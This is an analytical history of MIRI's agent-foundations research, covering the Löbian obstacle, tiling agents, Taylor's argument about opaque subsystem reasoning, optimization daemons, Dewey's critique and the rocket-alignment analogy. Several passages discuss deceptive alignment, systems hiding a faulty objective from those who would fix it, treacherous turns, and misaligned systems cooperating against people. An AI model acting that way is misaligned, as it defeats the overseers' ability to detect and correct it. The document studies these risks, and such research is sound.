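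One of the paper's methods, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. It also has a rule that if κ is above 0, whatever the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1.

This rule is sound. When κ is 0, the rule has no content, so it can't lead to false conclusions, and everything the theory proves is true for 0. That makes the rule correct when κ is 1, so everything the theory proves is also true for 1, and the same reasoning applies to each whole number after that.

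Suppose an AI acts only if it can prove that there will be no disaster for the next κ steps, and otherwise shuts down harmlessly. Its successor follows the same standard starting one step later, so before it acts, it will have proved that the κ steps after the handover are safe. The rule lets the parent conclude that the first κ − 1 of those steps really are safe. If the parent's own step is also safe, then the next κ steps are safe, which is what the parent had to prove. (If κ is 0, there are no steps to check.) The successor can approve its own successor in the same way.

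Each generation still trusts the next for one step fewer than the next one claims, but this does no harm here because κ can be any number. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented the result as a way around the obstacle, but only a partial solution to the underlying puzzle. Their extension to uncertain environments was crude.

Fallenstein and Soares showed in a 2014 conference paper that an AI can also trust itself too much. In their example, an AI must make sure that a button gets pressed someday, and it fully trusts its own future reasoning. It considers waiting until tomorrow. Tomorrow's version will either press the button or wait, having proved that a later version will press it. The AI concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can safely wait. It reasons the same way every day and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares called this the *procrastination paradox*.

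Any solution has to let a system trust its successors enough to make safe rewrites, but not so much that it can delay forever. Fallenstein and Soares discussed partial solutions in the same paper, including model polymorphism, which is related to the κ method.

MIRI's 2015 report on Vingean reflection mainly surveyed existing work on trust in successors and explained why that work used proofs. The usual model of a rational agent computes the expected value of each action, so to evaluate building a successor, it has to calculate what the successor will do. This conflicts with the Vingean principle, which says that an agent generally can't predict in detail what a smarter successor will do. MIRI's researchers thought real systems were unlikely to rely entirely on formal proofs, but they considered proofs the best available model of reasoning about a successor in general terms.

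### Whether the obstacle survives probability

Soares and Fallenstein anticipated the objection that the obstacle might be an artefact of formal logic, since real AI systems deal mostly in probabilities. They replied that many of the same obstacles carry over straightforwardly to early probabilistic logics. Fallenstein had pointed out in the interview that Löb's theorem is related to many other results, including Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. She thought adding probabilities was unlikely to remove all the difficulties with self-reference. In 2014 she found that the procrastination paradox also affects a probabilistic logic that Christiano and others had developed at MIRI.

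*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the original obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Step 2 requires a proof that *T* is reliable, but a probabilistic agent can just be very confident that it is.

These claims are compatible. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent an agent from being 99.99% sure that *T* proves only true things. But somebody still has to explain how an agent should reach that confidence and use it without running into something like the procrastination paradox. According to Demski and colleagues, Armstrong didn't show that any probabilistic agent would tile.

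Progress on this was slow. The index page *tiling agents* lists a June 2018 post titled "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard", so logical induction had not solved the problem by then. It took until 2025 for Demski and colleagues to sketch basic results for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory.

Armstrong's point also weakens the argument from billions of rewrites. If every generation relies on the same theory, doubt about that theory doesn't accumulate. A designer who is 99.99% sure that *T* is sound accepts a 0.01% risk once, however many generations use it. Other risks, such as a separate programming error in each rewrite, do accumulate. Formal proof is a good way to find many of them, but people can use it for that without solving the Löbian obstacle.

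### Steinhardt's objections

At the start of the October 2013 conversation, Steinhardt disagreed that reflection was "well-acknowledged to be an important problem in AI". He described the field fairly, but a problem can be important before researchers recognise it. He gave stronger reasons in an online exchange with Fallenstein.

He observed that people predict their own future behaviour fairly well without running into Löb's theorem. Software engineers also routinely prove facts about programs, although no method can settle such facts for every program. He suggested that an AI could choose rewrites that were easy to check. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into a limited number of groups and verify the new program against this simplified model, or it could accept only rewrites that came with a proof of safety.

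Fallenstein answered that MIRI's work started from this last rule. People find the rule reassuring because they believe that whatever *T* proves is true. The AI has to reason in the same way, because it can't examine all of its descendants. The 999,999th AI in the chain, which will build the millionth, will be far smarter than the first and will use principles the first doesn't understand. So the first AI needs a general argument that safe systems build safe systems, and that kind of argument leads to the obstacle. Checking a particular piece of code line by line doesn't lead to it, so the success of existing verification tools is weak evidence.

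Fallenstein also thought human beings were a poor comparison because they barely modify themselves. Muehlhauser gave himself as an example. His move from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism greatly changed how he handled evidence, but as far as anyone knows his brain kept using the same basic learning algorithm. Fallenstein said that a person who rewrote their own brain billions of times would also need proofs to do it safely.

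Steinhardt was most persuasive when he asked for a concrete case. He said MIRI's argument was very abstract, and that every example he could think of from his own work on AI and verification suggested the opposite. Fallenstein admitted that she could describe only toy systems that ran into the obstacle, because nobody could yet write down a general AI. She defended the argument's logic well, but gave little reason to expect that real systems would depend on it.

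Muehlhauser pointed out that formal verification works badly for large systems and takes people a great deal of labour. Fallenstein nevertheless expected a Friendly AI to prove theorems about all its own parts. She thought a designer starting from scratch could give the AI intuitions about code that were easy to turn into proofs, and the AI wouldn't get bored. The theorems could be modest for parts that can recover from mistakes. For instance, the AI might prove only that its image-processing algorithm always finishes within a certain number of steps. She did not want it to rely on such loose guarantees for the code that checks future rewrites.

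In 2016 a reviewer for Open Philanthropy summarised MIRI as believing that robust reasoning would resemble logical reasoning closely enough to run into the same obstacles. MIRI replied that its systems needn't be "meaningfully analogous" to theorem-provers "in any stronger sense than humans are". This reply helps answer the objection that real AI won't run on proofs, but it also makes the Löbian obstacle weaker evidence about real AI, because the obstacle doesn't seem to cause trouble for people.

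Fallenstein hoped for "insights that lead to insights" that would one day help somebody build a safe system. She didn't expect the theorems to apply directly to a future design. This argument is hard to refute, but it would also justify research on many other toy problems.

### If people inspect each step

The argument from self-modification adds three premises to MIRI's case:

- An AI system will build or become a smarter one.
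- It will do so largely without human review.
- Its reasoning about the successor must be nearly certain.

Fallenstein based the first two on I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, the runaway self-improvement that Yudkowsky called "Foom". She thought MIRI should start before anyone knew how such systems would work, because if it waited, there might not be enough time before the explosion. She admitted that starting this early risked taking the wrong approach.

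The first premise still holds in a slow takeoff, because each generation of AI can help build the next even if no system rewrites itself and people run the whole process in a laboratory. But people can then test each new system, compare it with the last and refuse to release it, so they, rather than the earlier AI, decide whether to trust the successor.

Review also relaxes the demand for near-certainty in each redesign. Suppose there are 20 major redesigns and each has a 1% chance of corrupting the system's goals. Without review, the goals survive with a probability of about 82%. If reviewers independently catch and correct nine out of ten errors, that rises to about 98%. A 2% risk is still far too high if failure means catastrophe, but reducing it to 1% would require a risk of only about 1 in 2,000 per redesign after review. For the same 1% total, Fallenstein's billion unreviewed rewrites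 required a risk of 1 in 100 billion per rewrite.

The Löbian obstacle is much less urgent when people approve the successor. They don't have to reason inside the theory the successor uses, or prove that their own standards are sound before applying them. They can also change those standards when an earlier system turns out worse than they expected.

The Vingean principle still applies to people, though, because they can't predict every action of a system smarter than they are. They too need general reasons to expect it to behave well, such as knowledge of its goals and of how it chooses its actions. A slow takeoff gives people more time and evidence to find such reasons, but doesn't remove the need for them.

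Human review can also disappear gradually. As designs become harder to understand, people may leave more of the checking to AI systems, first because the systems are faster and later because people can no longer do it themselves. One AI would then be judging another on people's behalf, as in MIRI's argument, but without a sudden intelligence explosion. How much MIRI's theory would help in that case depends on whether its results about proofs ever extend to the reasoning those systems use.

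## The argument about reasoning that designers cannot see into

The Löbian obstacle arises for systems that reason by proof, but the most impressive AI systems of 2017 came from machine learning. In February of that year, Jessica Taylor published an argument for HRAD that starts from machine learning. She wrote it after conversations with Soares and Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, and presented it as her own understanding of some of MIRI's motives.

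Taylor distinguished two kinds of reasoning. *Top-level reasoning* is what a system does in a way its designers understand, usually because they chose the algorithm. *Subsystem reasoning* is what the top-level reasoning gives rise to, and by default the designers don't understand it as an algorithm. Three of her examples were:

| System | Top-level reasoning | Subsystem reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
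| AlphaGo | Searching a tree of moves, playing against itself, adjusting its networks | Whatever the policy network does to suggest a move |
| Deep Q-learning, a method for learning to play video games | The learning rule, random exploration, adjusting the network | Whatever the network does to predict the future score |
| Genetic selection of game-playing programs | Keeping the programs that score well and combining them | Whatever those programs do to choose an action |

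Taylor thought the top level explained most of AlphaGo's performance, because its designers knew how the search worked and how the networks learned. With enough computing power, genetic selection might instead produce programs that plan far better than the simple procedure that selected them, and their planning would then determine what the system did.

### The argument in five steps

The argument is about *good consequentialist reasoning*, which means predicting what would follow from different plans and choosing between them on that basis. People do this when they forecast how an organisation will behave, carry out a plan that takes years, or learn a skill because it will be useful later. A *pivotal act* is an action with effects large enough to decide how the arrival of powerful AI turns out. MIRI hoped for a beneficial one, such as preventing anybody from building an AI that would destroy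 the world. Taylor's steps were:

1. The first AI systems capable of pivotal acts will use good consequentialist reasoning.
2. AI development on its default path will not produce this reasoning at the top level.
3. So the first such systems will have it only in their subsystems.
4. A subsystem that reasons this way will probably come with a more or less random goal, which will not match human interests.
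5. So the default path leads to powerful systems with the wrong goals, and to catastrophe.

The designers don't know the subsystem's goal because they can't read it, and this would be true even if the subsystem did nothing to hide it. A subsystem that reasons well about consequences might also work out that hiding its goal would be useful, but the argument doesn't require the system to mislead anyone.

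### Whether powerful systems need general reasoning

Cotton-Barratt replied to each step in the comments. He accepted that the third step follows from the first two, had no strong view on the second, and was most doubtful about the first. He expected the earliest systems capable of pivotal acts to reason about consequences only within certain domains, as AlphaGo reasons about the consequences of moves but not about consequences in the physical world. This expectation made him think that limiting a system's domain was a promising approach, though he was still concerned that some domains might be broad enough for a misbehaving system to do great damage.

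Taylor was somewhat sceptical of the first step too. She thought it depended on how much competitive advantage general reasoning would give a project, and how large a lead the safer projects would have. A company with a narrow, safe system wouldn't need to take the risk if it could stay ahead of one with a general system.

Another commenter asked whether the first step was necessary. Even if an AI doesn't reason about consequences in general, the people using it do, because they have to pick a pivotal act out of everything they could do with it. The commenter suggested applying the rest of the argument to the people and the AI together. This helps the argument less than it seems to, because the people in the combined system have human goals and can discuss them, which leaves much less reason to expect the system's goals to be random.

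Cotton-Barratt also thought the last step added an assumption, since systems with the wrong goals would be less likely to cause a catastrophe if they were only modestly powerful. Taylor answered that a system capable of a pivotal act is extremely powerful by definition. But Cotton-Barratt pointed out that there might never be a single system that powerful, and there might instead be many systems with different wrong goals, none of which could take over alone. He was uncomfortable with this, but didn't think it had to end in catastrophe. Taylor agreed that pivotal acts mostly make sense if one project gets far ahead. She worried that in a more gradual takeoff, misaligned systems would find ways to cooperate with each other.

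The second step has held up best. Taylor supported it by saying that theory usually lags behind practice and that nobody had a theory of good reasoning even in principle. She allowed that researchers might develop enough practical understanding without one. AlphaGo's tree search, for example, handled a small part of logical uncertainty without a formal theory, and this had caused no trouble. MIRI had a strong intuition that the lack of theory would eventually cause trouble, though Taylor said she was somewhat confused about the details. The second step describes today's large language models well. Their designers understand the training procedure, but nobody can fully explain the reasoning it produces in the network.

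### Optimization daemons

The fourth step, on where the wrong goals come from, matters most for alignment. Cotton-Barratt's first intuition was that training would constrain a subsystem's goal, often to something reasonable, because it would remove subsystems whose useless goals made them perform badly. Taylor replied that very different goals can produce the same behaviour. A subsystem whose goal is to win may score just as well as one that has an entirely different goal but needs to win to achieve it. She still thought it plausible, though unlikely, that a subsystem's goal would match its task if the subsystem's survival depended directly on its performance.

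One of Taylor's examples had shaken Cotton-Barratt's confidence. Some of the programs that Solomonoff's learner uses as hypotheses simulate worlds with intelligent beings in them, and Taylor thought those beings' reasoning could come to dominate the learner's predictions.

MIRI's researchers called reasoners that arise in this way daemons. Arbital's *Optimization daemons* defines a daemon as an optimizer that forms inside a system because something else is optimizing that system very hard. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons*, the Arbital page probably dates from 2016, and Wei Dai had raised a similar idea on a mailing list in December 2003.

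The standard example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured DNA that made copies of itself, and in one species this produced brains that could plan. At first, the brains' goals tended to promote reproduction, which is why selection had kept them. Then people began to share what they knew, and their abilities grew very quickly. They still pursued many of the same goals, but in ways that no longer led to more copies of their DNA, such as having sex with contraception.

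This supports a weaker version of the fourth step. Human goals were never random with respect to reproduction. They were things that used to go with it, such as sex and food, and they came apart from it when conditions changed. If AI training works the same way, a subsystem's goal will be related to what its designers rewarded but will not be the same thing. That is still dangerous in a powerful system, and it is an example of context change, since no ancient human pretended to care about DNA. (In 2019 a group of researchers described a further possibility, *deceptive alignment*, in which such a subsystem behaves well during training in order to keep its goal.)

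Arbital gives four conditions and says that at least one should hold wherever a system applies optimization pressure:

- The pressure is too weak to create a daemon, and people know this reliably.
- The thing under pressure is too simple to contain one. Arbital's example is a three-layer neural network without loops and with fewer than a trillion neurons.
- The AI understands the problem well enough to avoid creating other reasoners.
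- Any reasoners it does create share all of its goals and safety properties, including its shutdown button.

The first two conditions limit how capable the system's parts can be. The last two require a top level that understands optimization, and this requirement is the page's strongest support for HRAD. But the page contains no theory of how to meet these conditions, and its evidence is a single case of natural selection, which differs in many ways from training by an engineer, who can inspect the network, change the reward or stop training.

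In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (11 February 2017), Taylor asked whether daemons would threaten even an ideal agent. The agent in the example wants a rocket that will reach Neptune. It can think about rockets itself, or it can simulate an alien civilisation and ask the aliens for a design. The aliens' rocket might work but carry robots programmed to serve the aliens' ends.

Her toy version replaces rockets with strings of bits. It uses a hash function, a scrambling procedure that is easy to run but very hard to reverse. A string is a working design if the function turns it into one that begins with 100 zeros. The string's first bit shows whether the design is treacherous. The aliens know two working designs, one treacherous and one not, and send the treacherous one. The agent can quickly check that this design works, but finding another would take about 2¹⁰⁰ guesses (a million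 trillion trillion). It cares more about reaching Neptune than about avoiding treachery, so it uses the design.

The agent can read the first bit, so the aliens have not deceived it. They have power over it only because they know something it doesn't. Taylor answered that an agent simulating the aliens should in principle be able to learn whatever they learn. It would then have both designs and could choose the honest one. She noted that logical induction falls short of this ideal, because its traders can use a fact before the market's prices reflect it.

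Twelve days later she partly changed her mind. In *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system*, she argued that the most efficient agents would have daemons and would have to spend resources defending against them. Whales get cancer, for instance, but a cancer that took over a whale could not find food, and any animal that could live as whales do would need its own defences against cancer. So an agent's defences need not put it at a disadvantage against agents with other goals.

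The overhead could be large if the problem recurs at every level. Taylor imagined a world that spends 10% more on security against its nations, while each nation spends 10% more on security against its cities, and so on downwards. If the increases multiply, the total is about 2.6 times as large after ten levels and 6.7 times as large after twenty. She wasn't sure that AI systems would have this structure. A commenter doubted that a well-constructed mind would develop sophisticated daemons, since the human visual system never seems to attempt a takeover. By the end of February, MIRI's researchers had a clear worry about where misaligned goals might come from, but no theorem or experiment showing how often such goals would arise.

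### What a theory of good reasoning would be for

Taylor described HRAD as an attempt to discover a simple core of good consequentialist reasoning and get people to build AI around it. If designers knew how such reasoning worked, they could write it into the top level of the system. They would know which part held the system's model of the world, which held its goal, and how it chose between plans. The system would also have less need for a planner that arose by itself inside some subsystem.

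Soares objected to one part of Taylor's account, the claim that MIRI intuitively expected the core to be important for making AI capable. He said his own intuition was that good reasoning has a short description, and that people who understood it could design systems in which the important reasoning happens "in transparent boxes rather than black boxes". As with decision theory, he expected that people could build highly capable AI without this understanding, but that such AI would be much harder to align.

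If opaque systems can be just as capable, as his correction allows, nobody has to use the transparent design, and MIRI would have to persuade the leading projects to adopt it or hope that it worked better. A transparent top level would also have to reason at least as well as any subsystem that learning might produce beneath it. Otherwise the subsystems would end up doing most of the reasoning again, as in the case of genetic selection. One commenter on Taylor's essay expected this to happen, predicting that subsystems would dominate by improving themselves quickly and would end up as piles of hacks with no simple description.

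The argument therefore depends heavily on whether good reasoning has a short description. Rice and Manheim distinguish between a precise theory that might let people build at least one advanced system they understand and one that might let them predict the behaviour of any system, including one that someone else has trained. Soares's argument requires only the first, which is far less demanding. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for the second, although some critics seemed to think MIRI was promising it.

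Even the first may be impossible. Paul Christiano expected the details of good reasoning to be messy, and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought MIRI's theories would always be too imprecise to build several more layers on top of them. People were still arguing about this in 2026, in the comments on *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment. One commenter thought intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those of physics. Someone replied that physics, life and computation must also have looked too complicated before Newton, Darwin and Turing. A field can look messy just before somebody finds its theory, but many fields that look messy really are, as the person who replied partly admitted.

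Taylor also conceded that, even if a simple core exists, nobody had cleanly argued that decision theory and MIRI's other topics were the right way to look for it. Researchers could instead study, for example, how to train systems that learn a model of their environment and plan with it. She thought the choice of topics rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly. Her five steps give a reason to worry about opaque reasoning, but they would support work on counterfactuals only when combined with MIRI's separate arguments for that topic.

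### Other ways to avoid the conclusion

Rejecting each premise suggests a different research programme. Someone who rejects the first premise can build limited AI tools and leave general reasoning to people. Taylor worried that this would take a lot of human labour and produce worse plans than a superintelligent reasoner would. Someone who rejects the second can expect ordinary algorithms to stay understandable, and can concentrate on giving them the right objectives.

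A related option is to build an AI that performs one limited task, such as a pivotal act, instead of trying to bring about the best possible future. In the 2026 comments, Wei Dai recalled that by 2016 MIRI had been moving towards this kind of system from its earlier plans for Friendly AI. Taylor thought that the designers of such an AI would ideally need to know less about good reasoning, and that its subsystems might be too small to develop good reasoning on their own.

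Christiano accepted that people might be unable to read the best reasoning, and tried to align AI through the way it learns. Suppose a person spends an hour on a task and trains an AI to do the same task in a millisecond. That AI could do 3.6 million such tasks in an hour. If somebody can break a much harder problem into pieces of this size, the AI can work through them and train a successor to solve the whole problem in a millisecond. The process then repeats. Christiano hoped for a series of AIs that were each much smarter than the last but still reasoned in ways people would approve of if they knew more and thought faster.

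He did not think the AI needed to understand human values perfectly. It would need only the vaguest idea of people to guess that they would not approve of being killed. An AI that started with a roughly right idea would ask its users what they wanted and avoid manipulating them, and their answers would improve it.

Wei Dai's main objection was that a competitor's AI might have no overseer, or a careless one, and could use powerful techniques that a careful overseer would reject. The AI with the careful overseer would then fall behind. Others worried that small errors would accumulate from one AI to the next. Christiano gave his approach about a 50% chance of working and said MIRI's view was "obviously not". Bensinger said the two sides partly disagreed about which approaches looked easy. He thought a typical game theorist would find MIRI's framework of agents with goals much less strange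 than a chain of AIs training each other.

Christiano also argued that MIRI would face many of the same difficulties he did. For example, both approaches had to make a learning system reliable in unfamiliar conditions, and both had to break thought into smaller steps. MIRI's steps had to be simple enough for a programmer to specify in advance, while his only had to be simple enough for a person to carry out during training. He took this as a reason to work first on the shared problems, which he didn't think included decision theory or logical uncertainty.

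### MIRI's own work on machine learning

MIRI had already started to hedge in 2016, when it announced its machine-learning agenda and said it would split its research time about evenly between that and its older agenda. The new agenda was meant for a future in which advanced AI arrived fairly soon and was developed fairly directly from the machine learning of the time, while the older agenda did not assume either.

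Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, proposed eight topics. Three of them involve keeping people in the loop:

- A system should notice when its training has left a question open, and ask. In a well-known parable, an army's neural network learned to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, but all the Soviet photographs were from sunny days and the American ones from cloudy days, so it had learned to recognise brightness. A better system would notice that it had never seen a Soviet tank under cloud.
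- A system should be able to imitate people reliably at difficult tasks.
- It should act in ways that help a human overseer judge its work.

The other five concern systems that act without supervision. Their goals should refer to the world and not just to their sensors. They should interpret concepts cautiously, so that a cooking robot with an empty fridge does not treat the cat as food. They should have few side effects, and they should stop once they have done a job well enough. They should also have no incentive to manipulate or deceive people or compete with them for resources.

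None of this requires a complete theory of good reasoning, and some of the topics came from conversations with Christiano. MIRI still thought alignment would be much harder without such a theory. But the strongest version of Taylor's argument is that a system with opaque reasoning would almost certainly have the wrong goals. That is hard to reconcile with MIRI's decision to spend half its time on machine learning, which makes more sense if MIRI was unsure which kind of AI would come first.

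In the new agenda, Taylor and Yudkowsky's group also explicitly cited the risk of deception. They pointed out that a system that knows its objective is faulty has an incentive to hide the fault from anyone who might fix it. They gave this as a reason to study ways of removing such incentives. MIRI classed this research as error tolerance rather than HRAD.

### Daniel Dewey's assessment

The most detailed outside judgement of HRAD came later in 2017 from Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down MIRI's case, but most versions seemed neither to capture MIRI's views nor to persuade anyone. In the version he found most convincing, people will at some point no longer be able to intervene in an advanced AI system. If they build it without a satisfying account of how it should reason and decide,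 they will make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment. They therefore need such an account before they build the system. This argument doesn't depend on any particular kind of failure, deceptive or not.

Dewey agreed with much of it. He found the existing theories unsatisfying in most of the ways MIRI did, and thought people should be very worried about an advanced AI if they had no description of it that gave them confidence. But he doubted that HRAD would supply the description. He put the chance that it would apply to advanced AI at roughly 25%, for several reasons:

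- He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anybody predict, explain or fix a problem in a real one. AIXI was the obvious candidate, and two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him only that it inspired them.
- The descriptions might be too demanding for any practical system to follow, and approximations might lose the properties that made them attractive.
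- Even if someone could describe a neural network as an approximation to Solomonoff's method, the description might be no help in understanding how the network worked or failed.

Dewey also thought that good basic science would have won more support from AI researchers. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to review five HRAD papers, and they saw little potential for the work to reduce risk. Several of the reviews were careful and some praised the technical work, so Dewey didn't think poor communication explained the lack of support. MIRI's other topics, such as corrigibility, had attracted much more interest from researchers.

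He treated philosophers' lack of interest differently from AI researchers'. He was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, and blamed its poor reception on social factors. A few philosophers who had studied the work seriously had told him it was good, and he had heard nothing similar from AI researchers.

Given these doubts, Dewey gave a 20% chance that mature HRAD would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. He lowered this to 10% to allow for other research. He was about 75% confident that other approaches were more promising, above all training AI to reason from human examples and feedback. His view of these approaches relied heavily on Christiano.

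### The replies to Dewey

Soares thought Dewey's summary of MIRI's reasons was decent but wanted to change its claim about minor mistakes. He meant choices that seem small early in the design but make the finished system extremely hard to align. His example was the decision in the early 1970s to have the C programming language mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programs that run past the end have caused security flaws ever since.

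Soares did not expect a mistake of this kind to lead directly to catastrophe. He thought a team that cared about safety would most likely fail in one of two ways. It might never get a general AI to work, or it might easily see that its AI was misaligned but be unable to fix it in a reasonable time. In the second case, the AI's behaviour reveals the problem, so this part of his case for HRAD does not depend on the AI deceiving its designers. He did list systems that mislead their programmers as one of several failures that MIRI expected, and he hoped that a better general understanding would help with all of them.

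Soares said AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas that researchers already used separately. He preferred to point to the ideas themselves, such as tree search and Bayesian probability. Kaj Sotala suggested temporal logic as a closer parallel. Programmers use it to state exactly how several processes should share the same data. It doesn't describe a whole program, but it helps them avoid a type of error that is easy to make and hard to find. If HRAD were like this, it could be useful without being the complete description Dewey had in mind.

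Wei Dai thought Dewey was comparing MIRI's approach, which had faced years of criticism, with Christiano's, which hardly anyone had examined. He estimated that Christiano's ideas had received at most a tenth as much online discussion as MIRI's. Jacob Steinhardt answered that he found Christiano's ideas easier to understand, even though Christiano had also written far less to justify them. Wei Dai also noted that all four of Open Philanthropy's advisers on MIRI, including Steinhardt and Christiano, either came from machine learning or favoured approaches based on it. Steinhardt replied that he was quite critical of deep learning himself, and that he couldn't think of anyone outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano.

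Dewey said much of his remaining hope for HRAD depended on advanced AI not looking much like the systems of 2017. Since then, the most capable systems have come from machine learning, and their developers train them partly on human examples and feedback, though not with Christiano's full scheme. In the 2026 comments, even an early contributor to the work on programs that cooperate by proof called agent foundations "extremely fun" but saw little connection to the AI that companies were building. This evidence strongly supports Dewey's prediction about HRAD. It doesn't show that the alternative is safe, since Taylor worried about what happens when people build powerful systems whose reasoning they can't read.

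Dewey supported keeping MIRI's programme at about its existing size, because few others would do the work if it turned out to matter. He also thought that if people needed a deeper theory, some earlier AI systems would probably fail in ways that revealed the need, and researchers who cared about alignment would notice. He made an exception for treacherous turns, which he was fairly sure would not show up in earlier systems.

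## Reducing confusion as the goal, and the comparison with rocketry

The year after Dewey's assessment, MIRI published *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a fictional dialogue in which Yudkowsky defended research that seems remote from its purpose. The characters live in a world that has aeroplanes but no calculus or theory of gravity. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute and wants people to be able to land on the Moon. Alfonso can't see how her work will help.

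Alfonso has heard that future "spaceplanes" might attack cities, or that evil spirits might possess them and turn them against their own engineers. Beth replies that the newspapers worry about spirits, but her institute worries that nobody knows how to aim. She says anyone who points a rocket at the Moon and launches it will miss. Her argument doesn't assume deception, since a rocket can miss without misleading anyone.

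### The cannonball

Beth's institute is working on the "tiling positions" problem, which is how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever, returning to its starting point each time. The researchers assume a perfectly round Earth with no air. Alfonso objects that nobody will reach the Moon by cannon, and that ordinary aircraft already avoid hitting the ground.

Beth agrees about the cannon. She uses it because people have had mathematics for aiming cannons since the sixteenth century, so she can say exactly where a given shot will land. For a rocket with changing thrust and air resistance, she can't even prove that it won't travel round the Earth in a square. She thinks anyone able to land a rocket on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so she is alarmed that nobody can solve it.

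Newton's mechanics gives the solution in one line. A ball moving at speed *v* in a circle of radius *R* accelerates towards the centre at *v*²/*R*. Gravity near the ground supplies an acceleration *g*, so the ball stays in orbit if *v* = √(*gR*), or about 7.9 kilometres per second. The same law of gravity governs the flight to the Moon, so solving this simpler problem is a step towards planning that flight.

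The institute also studies "logical undiscreteness", which involves adding up lots of tiny arrows. Alfonso imagines a pilot who drifts off course because he can't add them fast enough. Beth tells him the connection between the mathematics and a future rocket is less direct than that. Her researchers are trying to invent integral calculus because they keep needing to work out a rocket's position from its changing acceleration and don't know how.

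Most of the story has a counterpart in MIRI's research:

| In the dialogue | In MIRI's research |
| --- | --- |
| Aircraft engineering | The AI methods of the time |
| Pointing the nose at the Moon | Obvious ways to give a system a goal, such as rewarding good results |
| A detailed map of the Moon | A detailed account of what people value |
| A round Earth with no air | Unlimited computing power |
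| Tiling positions | Tiling agents, which approve successors like themselves |
| Logical undiscreteness | Logical uncertainty |
| Cannons | Agents that act only on formal proofs |
| Steering fins that stop working high up | Corrections that stop working on a very capable system |

Alfonso suspects that Beth wants mathematical certainty. She answers that she is trying to raise the chance of success from roughly 0%, not from 99% to 100%. She thinks a plan that only sounds as if it might work has almost no chance of reaching the Moon, while one that seems extremely solid might have an 85% chance. A theorem about a rocket in a vacuum doesn't guarantee anything about a real one, but engineers could add steering jets to the rocket's design and perhaps reach the Moon.

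### What the story takes for granted

The dialogue is a good answer to people who thought MIRI expected real AI systems to run on proofs. It is weaker as an argument that the research was necessary, because readers already know that Newton's theory exists and that Beth is on the right track. In 2018, nobody knew whether a comparable theory of intelligence existed, or whether a proof-based agent and a trained neural network obey the same laws, as a cannonball and a rocket do.

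Some readers pointed out that a rocket that misses the Moon usually does little damage, so engineers can learn from the failure and launch another. One defender replied that Yudkowsky was only illustrating the kind of work AI alignment needs. That is fair, but on that reading the dialogue gives no reason to do the theory before the launches. People built cannons before Newton and engines before thermodynamics. To show that AI is different, MIRI still needed the single-shot framing, which the dialogue only hints at when it mentions steering fins.

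*An Extended Rocket Alignment Analogy* adds that Newtonian mechanics was useful but not sufficient for reaching the Moon, since many of the other problems were at least as hard. Theory may also contribute less with AI, because someone who could calculate what an AI would do would still have to decide what it should do, while someone who can calculate how rockets move is already well on the way to choosing a course for the Moon.

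### What Soares meant by deconfusion

In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, published in November 2018, Soares called the purpose of this work "deconfusion", which means making it possible to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, told him that without this concept, most of MIRI's efforts would strike her as inane.

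Soares's first example is infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. In his view, the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and others had worked out since 1700, though he was no cleverer than those earlier mathematicians. For Cantor, two collections are the same size if their members pair off exactly. Adding eight items to the front of an endless list leaves its size unchanged, since every item can move eight places along. Subtracting infinity from infinity has no single answer, which resolves his question about subtracting it from both sides.

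Soares gave two more examples from the history of science. Michael Faraday understood much about electricity and magnetism but could convey it only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Archimedes reached some of the results of calculus roughly two thousand years before anyone had a version that was easy to teach. Soares argued that in both cases the field began to grow quickly only once people could pass the ideas on accurately.

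Faraday's case is less encouraging for MIRI than Soares suggested. Faraday could produce the effects he was confused about, and Maxwell's equations had to agree with them, but MIRI had no smarter-than-human systems to experiment on. Cantor is a closer match because he worked by thought alone, though nobody was relying on his theory to make a machine safe.

Soares also counted progress that involved no mathematics. He wrote that in 1998, even people who are now serious thinkers about AI risk said things that sound confused today. He listed typical remarks from that time, such as that the economy is already superintelligent, or that people could just unplug a dangerous machine. Twenty years later, he wrote, a fourteen-year-old could avoid these confusions by reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

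Soares also could not say what it means for a system to reason about the real world, though some difficulties of alignment seem to arise only in systems that do. Deep Blue and AlphaGo reason only about a board, which is one reason nobody fears that they will take over. Reasoning about the real world can't require a correct physical theory, because hunter-gatherers who believed in forest spirits did it well. He thought people were still too confused to state the alignment problem precisely.

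Soares judged the older research by the same standard. He was excited about logical induction because a few years earlier MIRI could not write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, even in principle, and now it could. Machine-learning researchers did not use logical induction, and he had never expected them to. This partly answers Dewey's complaint about the lack of practical successes, since Soares did not expect any so soon.

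Making reduced confusion the goal also makes progress hard to judge. Soares admitted that people had to recognise deconfusion mainly through abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. He added that once a confusion is cleared up, the insight usually sounds obvious, which makes the result look unimpressive.

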